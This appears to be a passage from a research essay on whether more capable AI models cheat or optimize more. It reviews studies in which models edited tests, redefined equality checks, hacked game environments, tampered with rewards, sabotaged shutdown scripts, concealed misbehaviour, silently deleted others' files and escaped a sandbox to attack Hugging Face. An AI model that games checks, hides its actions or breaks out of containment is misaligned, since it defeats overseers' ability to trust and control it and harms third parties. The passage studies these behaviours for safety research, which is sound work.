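The narrower claim about the make-up of errors still holds despite this criticism. A large model's failures may well be less repeatable than a small model's, because the large model has learned to answer many of the questions that the small model always gets wrong. But this doesn't show that larger models behave less coherently overall. One of the study's authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

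The finding about length has held up better, though its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one. The variation in answers would then reflect the questions rather than the models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, reports a related pattern in which a model with no reasoning mode repeated one wrong answer across rounds of testing, while a reasoning model's answers varied.

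One commenter on RobertM's essay found it odd to claim that more capable models are less coherent when developers are competing to build models that can stay on a task for longer. Another suspected that the study and its critics were using "coherence" in different senses. Google is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, in the sense that more of its parts work against each other. But it can now coordinate far more work toward a result. Danger depends more on this second kind of coherence, since a large, wasteful organization can still overpower a small, efficient one.

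### Contradictions in current models

Graham and colleagues also ran their own test on 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to Claude Fable 5. They wanted to exclude two innocent reasons why answers might vary, namely that a question is ambiguous or that the model has no preference between the answers. An earlier experiment shows how easily ambiguity can mislead researchers. Reasoning models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down, which looked like a drive for self-preservation, but the sabotage largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

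The test consists of 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is all right to drive home after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. The 16 models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers agreed on 71% to 94% of the questions.

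Models that researchers had deliberately trained into bad habits were much less coherent, so further training can reduce coherence. One version of GPT-4.1, trained to write insecure code, took the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question. When Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. For two models that had learned politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored coherence to its original level. But all this training was brief and used narrow data, whereas Arbital's argument is about strong, general optimization.

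This is a weak test of coherence, because a model that gives the same answer 20 times might still pursue different goals in different situations. Graham and colleagues also acknowledge that the questions they consider clear-cut resemble those that developers train models to answer consistently. The result shows that current models seldom contradict themselves on such questions, but it does not establish that coherence rises with capability.

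### Preferences that fit a utility function

A more direct test of the ideal is whether a single utility function fits a model's choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), as Graham and colleagues summarize it, Mazeika and colleagues gave language models thousands of choices between two options and fitted what statisticians call a Thurstonian model. This assigns each option x an average utility μ(x) and a random variation with standard deviation σ(x), and predicts that

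P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If A's average utility is one point higher than B's and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved steadily with scale. Circular preferences like the taxi traveller's would fit badly, so this is evidence that larger models make more consistent choices.

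Critics doubt that these choices reveal stable preferences. In one set of questions, models had to choose which country's citizens to save. A model with no preference still has to name a country, and it may follow a weak association with the country's name. If it follows the same associations every time, a utility function will still fit its choices. When Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option to forced choices, GPT-4o picked the neutral option in every comparison.

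Graham and colleagues describe three later studies that also count against the claim that larger models are closer to ideal optimizers. Ajayi and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model that picks A over B should also pick an improved version of A over B, but models at every level of capability often did not. Trhlik and colleagues (2026) found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on its task. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that the preferences a model states do not predict how it behaves on real tasks. This last result damages the claim most, because a utility function fitted to questionnaire answers is evidence of optimization only if the model acts on it.

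### Drift and hidden weaknesses

A model can also behave like a maximizer because it loses track of its instructions. In Roland Pihlakas's BioBlue experiments (2025), language models had to keep a quantity near a target, or balance several quantities, over many steps. They often did this correctly for a while and then drifted into increasing one quantity without limit. This resembles the extreme outcomes Yudkowsky predicts, but it doesn't support his explanation that they come from an agent following a flawed objective too well, because these models stopped following a sound one.

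Games allow a different comparison with the ideal, because every position has a best achievable result. Programs descended from AlphaZero beat every human at Go, so by human standards their ordinary play is very close to perfect. Yet by 2023, researchers led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave had trained an opponent that beat KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs, in more than 97% of games. The opponent lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering it into a kind of position that KataGo evaluates incorrectly. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. A follow-up study in 2024 tested three defences, including training against the known attacks, and newly trained attackers defeated all of them.

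These are older results about a narrow program that could not detect or correct its own weakness, so they don't refute Arbital's prediction about agents that can. But they show that a system can be nearly ideal in familiar situations and still make large, predictable errors in others. Such a system is far from argmax but will still beat anyone who doesn't know its weakness. If developers use a network like this to score another system's work, the second system may learn to exploit the same kind of error.

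## Whether more capable models exploit flawed objectives more

A system can exploit a flawed objective without coming close to maximizing it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course and not directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players. If an agent that simple can find such a flaw, more capable agents might find more flaws, or more harmful ones.

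In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed objectives more. They used nine flawed proxies in four simulated tasks: directing traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but also through longer training, finer control and better observations. As the agents became more capable, the true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, abruptly in four cases.

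One of the abrupt cases involved cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway no longer had to brake. But the average commute became much longer, since some passengers never arrived. A developer who had watched only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this change.

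Pan and colleagues define optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, which is the part of capability that the λ formula leaves out. Their results suggest that searching a wider range of policies can be dangerous even when the proxy looks sound, because the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most of their cases.

Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so both rewards rose. In two other comparisons, finer control and better observations lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same, so stronger optimization of the proxy does not fully explain why more capable agents sometimes did worse.

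### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Language models make the question harder to study, because a program can pass its tests without being an honest solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithm problems, and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer is 2 but the altered test requires 3. The researchers told the models to put the instructions first and leave the tests alone, so any model whose program passed had broken the rules.

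The eight models tested came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. GPT-5, the best at the original tasks, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong result. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized a particular test or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. One program counted how often the test had called it and changed its answer on the second call.

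More capable models generally had higher cheating rates, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The general trend is partly a product of the measure, which counts only successful cheating. Suppose two models each try to cheat on 80% of tasks, and the stronger one succeeds in 90% of its attempts while the weaker one succeeds in 40%. Their measured cheating rates would be 72% and 32%.

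The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any flaw it found in the tests. For o3, the rate fell from more than 85% to 33%. The stricter wording did not change the models' performance on the original problems by a statistically significant amount. On SWE-bench, letting a model give up and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 had the same abilities in every condition, so its abilities alone cannot explain how often it cheated.

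*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Palisade Research, which tests AI models. Palisade told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won fairly, while the earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs. Greater capability may explain o3's higher rate, but the two models also differed in their training. Neither experiment left the models an honest way to reach the goal, so their rates are weak evidence of how often models cheat when they could succeed honestly.

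### Rates among the newest models

METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that leading models were cheating on its research tasks in increasingly sophisticated ways. In one case, o3 altered the timing function, which falsified the measurement of its speed. A year later, METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

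GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR could not measure its ability reliably. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, so stronger models would not show higher rates just because they succeed more often. Its tasks ask a model to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within stated limits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI concluded that the details of a model's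 training matter a great deal.

Measured cheating could stay flat while actual cheating rises if stronger models hide their attempts better. AISI used another language model to find the attempts and treats its counts as minimums. In the ImpossibleBench study, similar monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the simpler tasks but only 42% to 65% on the complex ones. The monitors missed one case in which Claude Opus 4.1 justified breaking the specification as a way to keep old software working. Asking the models is also unreliable, since AISI found that they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

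The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

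| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

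Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and some of the most capable models available cheated least.

### Capability, reinforcement learning and care in training

These results challenge the expectation set out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026). They argue that any practical score compresses many human aims into a few signals, so very different behaviours can earn the same score. For example, a valid proof and an invented one may score the same if only the final answer is checked. Stronger optimization then pushes a model toward whichever behaviour is easiest, which they offer as an explanation of why cheating gets worse as models get smarter.

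Gray Swan's ranking is roughly the reverse of what we would expect if capability were the main cause of cheating. Comparisons within one company also count against that explanation. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and its later Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Claude Opus 5.5. But successive models differ in many ways besides capability, so better training may be hiding a harmful effect of capability.

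The evidence that reinforcement learning encourages cheating is stronger, because it includes comparisons within a single training run. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, o3's beliefs about its grader increasingly influenced its behaviour during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. It is much harder to tell whether the amount of reinforcement learning explains the differences between companies, because a fair comparison would need details of each company's training. The models at the top of Gray Swan's table probably had a lot of reinforcement learning. If so, the amount alone cannot explain the ranking, and something else in their training must have offset its effect.

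Care in training fits the pattern best. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates, and AISI interprets its own results as a sign that training methods, not just capability, substantially shape how often models cheat. However, the case for care rests partly on ruling out other explanations. Without an independent measure of care, we risk inferring that a company was careful from the low rate that its care is supposed to explain.

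A low rate may also mean that a model has become better at avoiding detection. METR considered GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. The incidents OpenAI had reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released about five months later, is that kind of model. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so GPT-6.2 Sol is unlikely to have trained on them, but it could still have recognized that it was being tested.

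Instructions given after training can also reduce cheating, but they don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it. The strictest instructions, which included a list of forbidden methods and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the models' overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even so, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

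The method of cheating also changed, from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test. This resembles what happened to the 50-kilogram rule in Yudkowsky's cauldron story. But most of the cheating here stopped, whereas a strict maximizer would have switched to another cheat whenever one was available and worth the risk.

The results make more sense if we distinguish the ability to cheat from the tendency to cheat. Wang and colleagues describe methods that range from padding an answer with words to rewriting the tests or tampering with the tools that record results. More capable models can carry out more of these methods, but how often they cheat seems to depend mostly on their training and instructions. AISI concludes that harm could grow even if models cheated no more often, because a capable model's cheats may be harder to detect and do more damage.

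### Tampering with the reward

Most of this behaviour is specification gaming, which is different from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. The best-known test for the latter is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), the Anthropic experiment that Turner cited. The models were trained on tasks that were easy to game, then given a chance to rewrite their own reward function. Zhong and colleagues note that the models sometimes also changed the training code to avoid being caught.

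Turner counted 8 trials out of about 33,000 (0.024%) in which the model tampered. An agent that always took the most rewarding action would have tampered nearly every time it saw how, so this is good evidence that the model was far from maximizing its reward. The experiment also shows that training on minor forms of cheating can occasionally lead to a serious form that nobody had rewarded.

We can't assume that 0.024% is a stable property of language models. If the model would have tampered once in a million trials without any pressure toward reward, then training multiplied the odds by about 240. Under the formula for P, doubling λ would square this multiplier, and the model would tamper in about one trial out of 18. The starting rate is invented, and real training may not follow the formula, but the example shows how more pressure can make a very rare event common.

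Since 2024 evaluators have reported many attempts by models to interfere with a score, including the altered timer. In another case, AISI accidentally gave a model a cybersecurity task that had no solution. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on a service on the open internet, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

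These attempts are more ambitious than hardcoding an answer, but they do not settle whether a model wants reward, because the models were trying to complete a task or get a passing result. The attempts are evidence against assuming that a model will treat the systems around its task as off limits.

### Whether cheating stays local

If a model learns to exploit a faulty programming test and changes in no other way, developers can repair the test and retrain the model. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, suggests that the damage can be wider. The researchers followed language models from initial training on text through reinforcement learning on coding tasks of the kind Anthropic uses. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, models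 that discovered how to cheat on those tasks then behaved badly in unrelated situations.

This result fits Turner's account of training, because a tendency that reward has strengthened can influence decisions elsewhere without any search over all possible plans. But it also means that a flawed objective can do harm well outside the situations where it is flawed, which makes a small error in a proxy harder to dismiss.

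Golechha and colleagues, who work at AISI, looked for the same effect outside a company's own training environment and, as their title says, found "some" of it. A commenter on their post pointed out that rates of misbehaviour were low on every test except Frame Colleague, and that the error bars were fairly wide. The commenter also noticed that the results seemed to conflict with Anthropic's on instructions that openly invite the model to cheat during training. A model with permission to cheat is supposed to have less reason to learn that it is the sort of system that breaks rules, but in the AISI experiments the instruction to "please hack" went with the highest average rate of misbehaviour.

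Misbehaviour therefore does spread, and how much it spreads depends on how the training is done. Faisal mentions another Anthropic study, from August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

Cheating can also spread without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but they cheated 94% of the time when they could see a teammate's successful cheat. Most copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. On new problems, with no teammate's work to look at, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

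In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These agents were copying an example rather than searching harder for a high score. But a developer who tests agents one at a time could greatly underestimate how often they will cheat in a group. Gray Swan's rates have this limitation if they describe agents working alone.

### Mild exploits and extreme outcomes

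Most known exploits do limited damage. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. In *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, its creators used a language model to help sort them by severity. About 41% caused no real damage, 38% caused a loss that the user could easily recover from, and 17% caused damage that was hard to repair. The remaining 121 rated reports, or 3.4%, involved irreversible or critical harm. These are unverified complaints, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an agent that did its job, so the figures don't measure how often agents misbehave. Only 6% of the reports concern reward hacking. Many of the others describe agents that did more than the user had asked.

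The most serious known case is from July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, in a supposedly isolated environment. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

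As in Yudkowsky's cauldron story, the agents pursued a narrow goal at the expense of people whose interests the score left out. The attack was still far from the outcome at the limit of optimization, where a system would seize any resources that could raise its chance of success even slightly. The agents were not close to ideal optimizers either, but they were skilled enough to break into another company's systems and had a goal that the break-in seemed to serve, which was enough to cause harm.

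No trained system has caused a large-scale outcome like the flooded workshop. This is weak evidence about the limit, because Yudkowsky and his critics both expected it. Yudkowsky predicted that the problem would be much less severe while systems had few options. For example, an agent that cannot build other agents cannot use them to guard a cauldron. If his view implied a 95% chance of no catastrophe by now and his critics' view implied 99%, the lack of one would shift the odds toward the critics by a factor of only about 1.04.

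Cases where a system had an extreme option and did not use it are more informative. The model in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* could rewrite its reward function but almost never did. GPT-5 could cheat on nearly every impossible LiveCodeBench task, but it stopped when instructed to report the flaw instead. These cases show that trained systems often pass up a higher-scoring plan, which is evidence against the forecast that current training produces anything like a maximal optimizer.

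They are less useful for predicting what a system will do with options it does not yet have. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, a smaller network merged onto the highway sensibly, but a larger one blocked the ramp. Researchers could learn more by giving successive models severe but simulated options and measuring how often each model takes them. A rate that stayed near zero as the models improved and the options widened would favour the critics. But the simulation would have to be convincing enough that the models did not recognize it as a test, and secure enough to contain them. The ExploitGym agents attacked Hugging Face from an environment that was supposed to be isolated.
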